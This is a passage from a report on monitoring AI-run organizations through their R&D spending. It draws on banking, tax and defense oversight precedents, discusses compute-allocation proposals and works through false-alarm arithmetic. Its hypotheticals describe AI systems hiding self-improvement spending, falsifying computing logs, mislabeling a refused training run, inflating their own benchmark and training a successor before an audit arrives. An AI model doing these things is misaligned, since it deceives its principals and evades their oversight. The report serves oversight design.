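Later evidence fits that prediction. *Big firms have different incentives* describes a study by Akcigit and Kerr that matched US Census data with a government survey of R&D from 1979 to 1989. Firms with more employees devoted a larger share of their R&D to processes. Among US public companies from 1976 to 2020, those with more active process patents than product patents also tended to be larger.

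Industries also divide R&D differently between products and processes. Oil refiners, whose products change little, concentrate on processes, while drug companies concentrate on products. Firms rarely publish the split, so researchers have often relied on counts of patents or new products. According to ITIF (2016), Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger argue that these counts underestimate process innovation, which rarely leads to a patent filing.

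A process benchmark also needs to express process R&D as a percentage of sales, which is the firm's R&D intensity multiplied by the share of its R&D that goes to processes. If a drug company spends 17.8% of its sales on R&D and a fifth of that goes to processes, its process R&D equals 3.6% of sales. If a refiner spends 0.5% of its sales on R&D and three-quarters of that goes to processes, the figure is only 0.4%. An overseer who looked only at the process shares would wrongly conclude that the refiner spends more on process R&D relative to its sales.

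Process R&D is the closest comparison in human-run firms, because it also pays off through better operations and is worth more to a larger organization. But both of Cohen and Klepper's assumptions could fail for AI. An AI-run logistics company might license its improved system to other firms or use it to enter a new business, so the improvement could be worth far more than what it saves on deliveries. The improved system might also help decide next year's research budget, which a better refining process cannot do. The process R&D ratio is therefore better as a low starting estimate than as a norm.

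Chip design software is a partial precedent for tools that help create their own successors. Engineers use programs from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence to lay out circuits and find mistakes, and the resulting chips run later versions of those programs faster. Both companies spent about a third of their revenue on R&D in 2024, according to their annual reports. But this cycle involves several companies, and a chip designer can refuse to buy an upgrade that isn't worth its price. When an AI-run organization improves its own AI, no outside customer decides whether the upgrade is worth buying.

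Software that companies build for themselves comes closer, since one system can forecast demand, set prices and plan deliveries for a whole retailer. Its cost is hard to find in company accounts because US rules require companies to capitalize much of it, and companies might not classify the work as R&D. Amazon, for example, reported spending $88.5 billion on technology and infrastructure in 2024, about 14% of sales. That figure combines research with the cost of running computers and includes Amazon's cloud business, so it can't serve as a benchmark for internal tools.

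### Proposals to track AI developers' research

Several organizations have proposed measuring what AI developers put into research, mostly by computing power instead of revenue. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations check its figures against its internal data.

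AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D computing power in one week of July 2026, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 reports that the company cautions against treating the 6% share as a measure of its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. Shares of computing power could underestimate self-improvement in the same way, since some of it needs little computing power.

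Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on how companies divide their computing power and how much of their AI research spending goes to computing. Governments might then publish only industry-wide totals. An overseer could compare a company with its industry without any company revealing its strategy, though companies could sort the same work into different categories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the computing power that five large developers use for research and for running their models, an alternative that needs no cooperation from companies.

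*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a more detailed system, in which companies would regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company would log every computing job, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and classify each job by whether it improves AI capabilities. In the paper's example, a developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers.

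Larsen and Dean would then cap the capabilities share at 15%. The developer in their example would have to cut that research by about three-quarters if its total computing power stayed the same. They chose the cap to slow AI development instead of basing it on what other industries spend. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year if it began in January 2027, but say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

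Like R&D intensity, the share of computing power used for research can fall while the research grows. If a developer went from using 64% of 100,000 chips to improve its AI to using 40% of 200,000, it would be using 16,000 more chips for that work. An absolute threshold avoids this problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of special rules for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI R&D. A company might try to split its spending among several legal entities, but the paper notes that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. OpenAI spent 19 times the threshold on R&D in 2025. The threshold identifies frontier developers, not organizations that serve themselves, so an AI-run company that spent $100 million on R&D would fall below it even if that were half its revenue.

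All these measures depend on what counts as improving AI. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's costs, including discarded work, to avoid a loophole. It would, however, exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather classify too much work as improving capabilities than too little, since companies may redescribe their work to avoid a limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to reserve a minimum share for safety and publish nearly all the code and results from that work. This would discourage them from using the safety share for capabilities, and auditors would not have to classify every experiment.

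Other proposals call for broader disclosure or apply only under certain conditions. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The think tank IFP would encourage companies to move resources from automated AI research to safety or wider use, but only after that research passed a risk threshold. None of these proposals uses the ratio of research spending to revenue to test whether an organization still serves its principals.

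### Firms that buy their AI

If an AI-run firm buys its AI from an outside developer, its own industry is the best benchmark for its product research. A furniture maker run by a purchased AI system still needs to design furniture, and its customers gain nothing if it spends at a chip company's rate on research.

The firm's payments for AI need a separate comparison, because they may appear as an operating expense. Other customers of the same supplier are a natural peer group. If the firm makes furniture and spends 2% of its revenue on AI services, while furniture makers of similar size spend 1% to 3%, its spending is ordinary. The comparison should include the cost of adapting the AI to the firm and of any extra computing power. People independent of the AI system should also obtain competing offers, since the system might favor a more capable version of itself even when a cheaper one would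 do.

### Firms that build their own AI

A firm that builds its own AI may face development costs that don't depend much on the firm's size. If a competitive system costs $200 million a year to develop, that is 20% of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales but only 2% for one with $10 billion, so no industry average could suit both. The overseer should first ask whether the firm should build AI at all.

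The price of similar AI from an outside supplier helps answer that question. If the smaller firm could license a comparable system for $60 million a year, the principals would be paying an extra $140 million for their own. They might have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or earning money by licensing the system. The comparison is less reliable if nothing on the market is as capable. Suppliers' prices may also be too low to last if investors are subsidizing them.

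If most of the firm's revenue comes from selling AI, today's AI developers are the closest peer group. The shares of their computing power and operating costs that go to R&D would be more informative than their ratios of R&D to revenue. A firm that builds AI mainly for its own use has no good peer group yet. Its best benchmark is an R&D limit that the principals set in dollars and computing power and revise when they see what earlier spending achieved.

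### Agencies and militaries without revenue

The US military has already tried using private companies as a benchmark. In *Defense Science and Technology Base for the 21st Century* (1998), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked at early-stage military research (basic research, applied research and advanced technology development) and considered it most similar to the research part of companies' R&D. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Science and Technology Funding* describes the two methods the Board suggested.

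One method applied the share of revenue that high-tech companies typically spent on research, 3.4%, to the whole defense budget. This gave $8.4 billion, about $1 billion more than the military was spending on research. The other method used the drug industry, where research made up 24% of R&D. At the time, early-stage research was about 21% of the Pentagon's RDT&E budget. These figures imply an RDT&E budget of around $35 billion, so a 24% share would also have come to roughly $8.4 billion.

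The two methods' agreement does not show that $8.4 billion was the right amount, because a company's revenue depends on what customers buy, while a defense budget depends on what Congress approves. The comparison also depends on which R&D spending is counted. By the same figures, the Pentagon was spending about 3% of its budget on early-stage research but 14% on all RDT&E. A later Board study compared part of the military's R&D with all of industry's. It defended a 3% target for early-stage research as in keeping with companies' total R&D spending as a share of sales, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

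The target had little visible effect. Early-stage research fell from 3.0% of defense funding in fiscal 1996 to 1.7% in 2011, then recovered to 2.2%. The share fell partly because the rest of the budget grew during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress generally decides on specific programs, and the overall percentages result from those decisions.

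Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon official, said that "R&D is not a variable cost," which is a reason to distrust such percentages altogether. Designing a new aircraft costs much the same whether the military buys 100 or 1,000. Likewise, the cost of developing an AI system that runs an army does not fall when the army loses a division.

An AI-run agency or military should therefore have a self-improvement budget, set in dollars, that the legislature approves as a separate item with its own limit on computing power. Comparison with similar agencies can still provide a rough check. For example, a tax agency could compare its AI spending per tax return with that of tax agencies in other countries. But a legislature can't determine how capable the AI needs to be from the drug industry's ratio or from a fixed share of the agency's total budget.

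### A firm with two businesses

Many organizations belong to more than one industry. Suppose an AI-run firm has $1,000 million in revenue, 80% from logistics and 20% from selling software. Comparable logistics companies spend 1% of revenue on R&D, and comparable software companies spend 15%. The weighted benchmark is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%.

The firm's expected research spending is therefore $38 million, with $8 million for logistics and $30 million for software. Software brings in a fifth of the revenue but accounts for nearly four-fifths of the expected research spending, so small errors in the assumptions about software affect the total most. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

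| Assumption | Expected R&D ($ million) | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 38 | 3.8% |
| Software is 10% of revenue | 24 | 2.4% |
| Software is 30% of revenue | 52 | 5.2% |
| Comparable software companies spend 7.5% | 23 | 2.3% |
| Comparable software companies spend 30% | 68 | 6.8% |
| The firm also uses $100 million of its own software | 53 | 5.3% |

If the overseer knows only that software provides between 10% and 30% of revenue, the benchmark could be anywhere from 2.4% to 5.2%. Each percentage point of revenue that moves from logistics to software raises the benchmark by 0.14 percentage points. Uncertainty about which software companies are comparable widens the range further, and ratios of half or twice the median are common within an industry.

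The last row covers software that the firm makes for its own trucks and warehouses. It brings in no outside revenue, so the basic calculation excludes it. Valuing it at $100 million adds $15 million to the expected research spending, but no customer has agreed to that price. If the AI system chose the value, it could raise its own benchmark. It could also raise the benchmark by expanding the software business, which might be a sound commercial decision or a way to justify a larger research budget.

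The weighted benchmark covers research for products the two businesses sell. If the firm spent $60 million on R&D, including $22 million to improve the AI that runs it, the other $38 million would match the benchmark. The $22 million would need to be compared separately, with the budget the owners had approved and the price of buying similar AI.

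## What departure from the benchmark would warrant scrutiny?

Unusually high research spending is enough reason to ask an AI-run organization for an explanation, but not to audit it. An audit should require a second, independent sign of drift, or evidence that the organization hid spending from its principals. These rules are based on arithmetic and on the experience of bank supervisors, tax authorities and auditors, but nobody has tested any threshold on AI-run organizations.

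### Four signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | Innocent causes | Drift it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A level far above the peer group's | Fast growth, low revenue, unusually productive research | Drift that starts from a low level, or that affects the peers too |
| A sharp rise above the organization's own past | Falling revenue, a new product, a rival's increase | A slow rise, or drift that was there from the start |
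| A departure that lasts for years | Long projects, a lasting difference in strategy | A short burst of heavy spending |
| Spending that exceeds or evades what the principals approved | Higher prices, bad forecasts, unclear categories | Spending that the AI system persuaded the principals to approve |

Once an overseer has chosen a peer group, it can easily check whether a company's R&D intensity is high, but honest firms in one industry differ widely. The comparison also fails if the peers all raise their spending together. Suppose forty logistics companies run on the same AI model, and a flaw in its training leads them all to overspend on self-improvement. The median would rise and none would stand out. Human-run companies carry less of this risk because different people run them.

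Comparing an organization with its own past can mislead an overseer when spending follows a product cycle. A chip company that releases a new design every three years might spend 14%, 15% and 22% of revenue in successive years. The overseer should compare the 22% with the same point in the previous cycle. If rivals raised their spending at the same time, competition is a plausible explanation for the increase, but that wouldn't show the increase was worthwhile.

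Slow drift is harder to catch. If an organization's ratio rose by a tenth every year, from 8.0% to 8.8% in the first year, it would reach 20.7% after ten years. An overseer who looked only for a 25% jump within a single year would miss the increase.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in weapons programs. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Defense Department must report to Congress when a major program's cost rises 15% above its current estimate or 30% above its original one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that Congress added the original estimate so that the department could not avoid a breach just by updating the current one. For the organization above, the 15% test would miss the yearly increases if the overseer reset the baseline each year, but the 30% test would catch them in the third year.

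An overseer who waits to see whether a departure lasts can rule out a single bad year for sales as the cause, but can't distinguish drift from a ten-year drug program. During the wait, an AI-run organization could rent a great deal of computing power, train a much more capable successor in six months, and return to its usual ratio before the overseer had a second annual figure.

Overseers can also get used to a warning sign that persists. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, keeps a list of banks for its staff to review remotely. Its inspector general, FDIC OIG (2022), found that case managers and senior managers disagreed about how important it was to review banks that kept reappearing on the list. GAO reports that since August 2023 the FDIC has told examiners to consider stronger action when a bank repeats a problem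 or leaves it uncorrected.

The last signal is the closest to drift itself, because it compares spending with what the principals asked for. An overrun can still be innocent. If the price of computing power rises by 20%, a $100 million budget becomes $120 million for the same work, and an overseer can check the price. Evidence of concealment, however, should count whatever the amount. If the principals refuse a $5 million training run and the AI system carries it out anyway and records it as "customer service," that is a worse sign than a $20 million overrun that it reports the same week.

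### Distance from peers, and the amount behind the ratio

Because R&D intensities are so lopsided, an overseer should measure distance from the peer group on a logarithmic scale:

distance = ln(organization's ratio / peer median) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the peers' ratios. With a median of 15% and a σ of 0.9, a ratio of 45% has a distance of 1.22, and about 11% of firms would be further above the median. A ratio of 5% has a distance of −1.22. Both are a factor of three from the median, although in percentage points one is 30 away and the other only 10. An organization with no R&D has no logarithm, so the overseer would have to consider it separately.

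Logarithms also separate the two causes of a change in the ratio, since

log change in ratio = log change in R&D − log change in revenue.

On this scale, a doubling is +0.69 and a halving is −0.69. The table uses the companies' spending and revenue figures from earlier years.

| | R&D | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2021 to 2023 | +0.05 | −0.38 | +0.43 |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2022 to 2023 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
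| Nvidia, fiscal 2023 to 2025 | +0.57 | +1.58 | −1.01 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | +0.90 | +1.26 | −0.36 |

Falling revenue accounts for almost nine-tenths of the rise in Intel's ratio of R&D spending to revenue. An overseer who watched only this ratio would have questioned Intel and ignored OpenAI, whose R&D spending grew the most.

The absolute amount an organization spends also limits what it can do. Spending 60% of $10 million in revenue on self-improvement comes to $6 million, while spending 2% of $50 billion comes to $1 billion, which could pay for a far more capable AI system. The overseer should therefore set a threshold in dollars and computing power above which an organization gets regular attention even if its ratio is ordinary.

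### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-run organizations have drifted, and a test flags 80% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990. It flags 8 organizations that have drifted and about 50 that haven't. So 14% of the flagged organizations have drifted, even though the test classifies about 95% of all 1,000 correctly. The share is this low because organizations that haven't drifted are 99 times as common, so 5% of them is a larger number than 80% of the drifted ones.

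The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common drift is, which nobody knows. It would be 64% if 100 of the 1,000 had drifted, but less than 2% if only one had.

The 80% and 5% figures are also generous for a test based on R&D intensity. The table below assumes that ratios are lognormal and that drift multiplies an organization's ratio without changing the spread. The 0.45 figure is a rough estimate based on Coad's finding that about a sixth of the variation in R&D intensity comes from changes within firms over time.

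| Comparison | σ | Multiple that 5% of honest organizations exceed | Drifted organizations caught if drift doubles the ratio | Increase needed to catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the peer median | 0.9 | 4.4 | 19% | 9-fold |
| With the organization's own average | 0.45 | 2.1 | 46% | 3-fold |

Comparing organizations with their peers would catch only a fifth of those that had doubled their ratio, while comparing them with their own past would catch nearly half. Even the comparison with the past would not catch the 80% in the example until spending had tripled, and its figures apply only to an organization with a trustworthy record from before it drifted.

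A second signal can remove most of the false alarms. The next table uses the original example, in which 10 organizations have drifted and the first test flags 80% of them and 5% of the rest.

| Rule | Drifted organizations flagged | Honest organizations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Both of two independent signals | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
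| Both of two overlapping signals | 7.2 | 24.8 | 23% |
| Either of two independent signals | 9.6 | 96.5 | 9% |

An independent second signal with the same error rates flags 80% of the 8 drifted organizations and 5% of the 49.5 honest ones. Nearly three-quarters of the organizations still flagged have drifted, but the overseer misses 3.6 drifted organizations instead of 2.

The third row assumes that the second signal flags half of the honest organizations that the first one flagged, and 90% of the drifted ones. This is roughly what would happen if the overseer repeated the same peer comparison a year later. In Coad's data, about three-quarters of the variation within an industry is lasting, so an honest firm in the top 5% one year has about an even chance of being there the next. Two years of high spending therefore provide far less evidence than two independent signals.

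Many other pairs of signals overlap too. A fall in revenue can raise an organization's R&D intensity above both its peers' and its own past level, so an overseer who treated these as two signals would count the same fall twice. A better second signal would use different evidence, such as a computing supplier's records. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power an AI company uses for its own AI agents with how much it uses to serve customers. This helps distinguish an increase in automated research from ordinary growth, because a growing company would normally need more computing power for both.

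Signals can also overlap among drifted organizations, because an AI system that hides spending from the accounts may also falsify its computing logs. A drifted organization that escapes one test may therefore be likely to escape the other. Requiring both signals would then remove false alarms but would not make the overseer much more likely to find the organizations that matter most.

### How well ratio screening has worked

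The FDIC's SCOR system is a close precedent because it uses financial ratios to choose banks for review. Examiners visit each bank every 12 to 18 months and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. Between visits, SCOR uses 12 ratios, such as overdue loans to total assets, to estimate the chance that a bank rated 1 or 2 will fall to 3 or worse. If the chance is at least 35%, a case manager must review the bank. The FDIC originally used 30%, but raised the cutoff after the weak economy of 2001 produced too many reviews for the time its staff had.

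In *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (2003), Collier, Forbush and two colleagues, all at the FDIC, compared SCOR's forecasts with the results of examinations four to six months later.

| Year | Examinations | Banks downgraded | Flags that were right | Downgrades that SCOR flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,465 | 16% | 42% | 73% |
| 1995 | 8,961 | 1.7% | 18% | 12% |
| All years, 1986–2002 | 126,505 | 5.7% | 37% | 45% |

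When downgrades were rare, SCOR's flags were right less often, as the base-rate arithmetic predicts, and the system also caught a smaller share of the downgrades. Collier and colleagues explain that in good times examiners tend to downgrade banks for weak lending standards or poor internal controls, which may not yet have affected the accounts. An AI-run organization's drift could also fail to show up in its accounts. Even so, from 1993 on, SCOR's flags were about nine times as accurate as choosing banks at random.

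Before BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone failed, SCOR gave both extremely good ratings because they had substantially misstated their condition. On-site examiners uncovered the fraud at both banks.

Some apparent false alarms may be early warnings. *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?* found error rates in the low to mid 30 percent range for both missed problems and false alarms, but a considerable number of the banks counted as false alarms later appeared to be high-risk. An overseer of AI-run organizations should therefore keep records of the cases it closes and review them a few years later.

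Tax authorities have had less success with large companies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scored US corporations with at least $10 million in assets by how likely an audit was to change their tax, then sorted them into six risk groups. TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, examined 10,755 audits in *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020) and found that 47% ended with no change to the tax return. The share was 55% among returns that the scoring system had selected.

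The score barely separated risky companies from safe ones. In the highest-risk group, 44% of audits found nothing to change, compared with 49% in the lowest. The score worked better for companies with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets, where the figures were 20% and 40%. Among the smallest companies in the program, audits found nothing to change more often in the highest-risk group than in the lowest. Audits that found nothing generally took as much time as those in which the company agreed to a change.

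In March 2021, the IRS began using a model that estimates each line of a company's tax return from the other lines, then scores the return by how far the reported figures differ from the estimates. An overseer could similarly estimate an organization's computing costs from its sales, customers and staff, and compare the estimate with the reported figure. However, TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found no data on how the resulting audits had turned out.

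In a pilot of a separate IRS model for individuals, audits produced more tax per hour, but a larger share of them found nothing. This can happen if the audits find fewer but larger errors. An overseer who cares most about a few very large, badly drifted organizations might accept the same tradeoff.

Accounting fraud is harder still to predict. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2021) compared seven models and found that even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they predicted. Beneish and Vorst judged all seven too costly for auditors. Several could still be worthwhile for regulators, who can limit how many investigations they open and whose inquiries do less damage to an innocent company's share price.

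A model that catches most offenders may still be of little use if it also flags many other companies. CoBS Insights' *Predicting Fraud Before It Happens* (2026) describes a model that has identified about 88% of the US listed companies that went on to commit fraud, often up to four years ahead. If 1% of companies were future offenders, about 15% of the model's flags would be right if it also flagged 5% of the other companies, but only about 4% would be right if it flagged 20% of them.

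### A graded response

AI developers already publish some figures that an overseer could use. However, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its figures would trigger limits. Most alarms would be false, so the first response should use few resources and be easy to reverse.

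| Response | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Any one signal | The organization reports its R&D and revenue separately, gives the cause, and forecasts when spending will return to normal |
| Independent audit | Two signals from different evidence, a failed forecast, or signs of hidden spending | Auditors chosen by the principals inspect accounts, contracts and computing logs |
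| Spending hold | The audit finds unapproved self-improvement, or the auditors can't trace the computing power | Self-improvement spending stays at or below the last approved level until the principals decide what to do |

The forecast matters because a capable AI system could write a convincing explanation for almost anything. The overseer can check a claim that research will raise sales by 10% within a year. If sales rise by 2%, the organization may have made an honest mistake, but it has lost the benefit of the doubt.

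The auditors should also question the people who approved the spending. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar test for AI developers, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can, and repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Applied to a budget, the test would show whether the principals understood a self-improvement plan before approving it.

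A graded response saves money but misses some drift. Suppose an explanation costs $20,000 and an audit costs $1 million and always detects drift. In the earlier example, auditing every organization that the first signal flags would cost $57.5 million and find the 8 that had drifted. Asking every flagged organization for an explanation and auditing only those with an independent second signal would cost about $10 million and find 6.4 of them.

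The more expensive policy finds another 1.6 drifted organizations for $47.5 million, or about $30 million each. That is too much if a drifted organization would waste $5 million of its owners' money, but worth paying if the organization runs a power grid or an army. For very large or dangerous organizations, one signal should therefore be enough to trigger an audit.

The strongest objection is that action can come too late. US law already requires increasingly severe action against a bank as its capital falls, but GAO reports that capital can start to fall after other signs of trouble appear, and that the system has not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. GAO wants Congress to consider additional triggers, such as poor management or too much exposure to interest rates. Supervisors had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as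 2018, but GAO found that they issued no enforcement actions over them before the banks failed in 2023.

An AI-run organization might use a similar delay to finish training its successor or move the evidence. Written deadlines would reduce that risk. For example, the overseer could allow 30 days for an explanation and automatically start an audit if none arrives. It should also secure the computing supplier's logs as soon as it asks for the explanation, since this would do little harm to honest organizations.

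Overseers may also be reluctant to cancel a program. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Defense Department must cancel a weapons program whose cost rises 25% above its current estimate, unless the department certifies that it should continue. Between 2007 and 2015, 37 programs exceeded one of the act's cost limits, 24 of them at this higher level. Only four of the 37 ended as a result, according to *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the campaign group POGO. The department later recertified the Sentinel missile program despite an 81% rise in its cost.

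Some of those programs may have deserved to continue, and the rule at least forced the department to defend them. But principals who depend on an AI-run organization every day might waive a hold in the same way. The hold could instead be automatic and require a vote of the principals to lift it.

A hold could also harm an honest organization, especially if its rivals kept improving their AI. It should therefore exempt security repairs, safety work and research on the organization's products. It need not leave machines idle. AI Futures Project, which has proposed limiting how much computing power AI developers use for research, points out that developers could use the rest to serve customers and earn revenue. The group also warns that a company might stockpile training data during a pause on training, so auditors would have to watch for that too.

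Some researchers doubt that a fixed threshold can capture the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one argued that making a red line more concrete also makes it a poorer guide to the underlying risk. That is a good reason to avoid an automatic hold based on R&D intensity alone. It is a weaker objection to asking for an explanation, because the exact threshold then matters little.

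An overseer could test the thresholds by auditing some organizations at random, including ones with no signals. The IRS does this in a research program to estimate how many taxpayers break the rules. If the overseer audited only organizations with signals, it would learn how many signals were false alarms but not how much drift they had missed.

This would take many audits. If 1% of organizations had drifted, 30 random audits would have a 74% chance of finding none, even if every audit were perfect. The overseer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and there may not be that many large AI-run organizations for some time.
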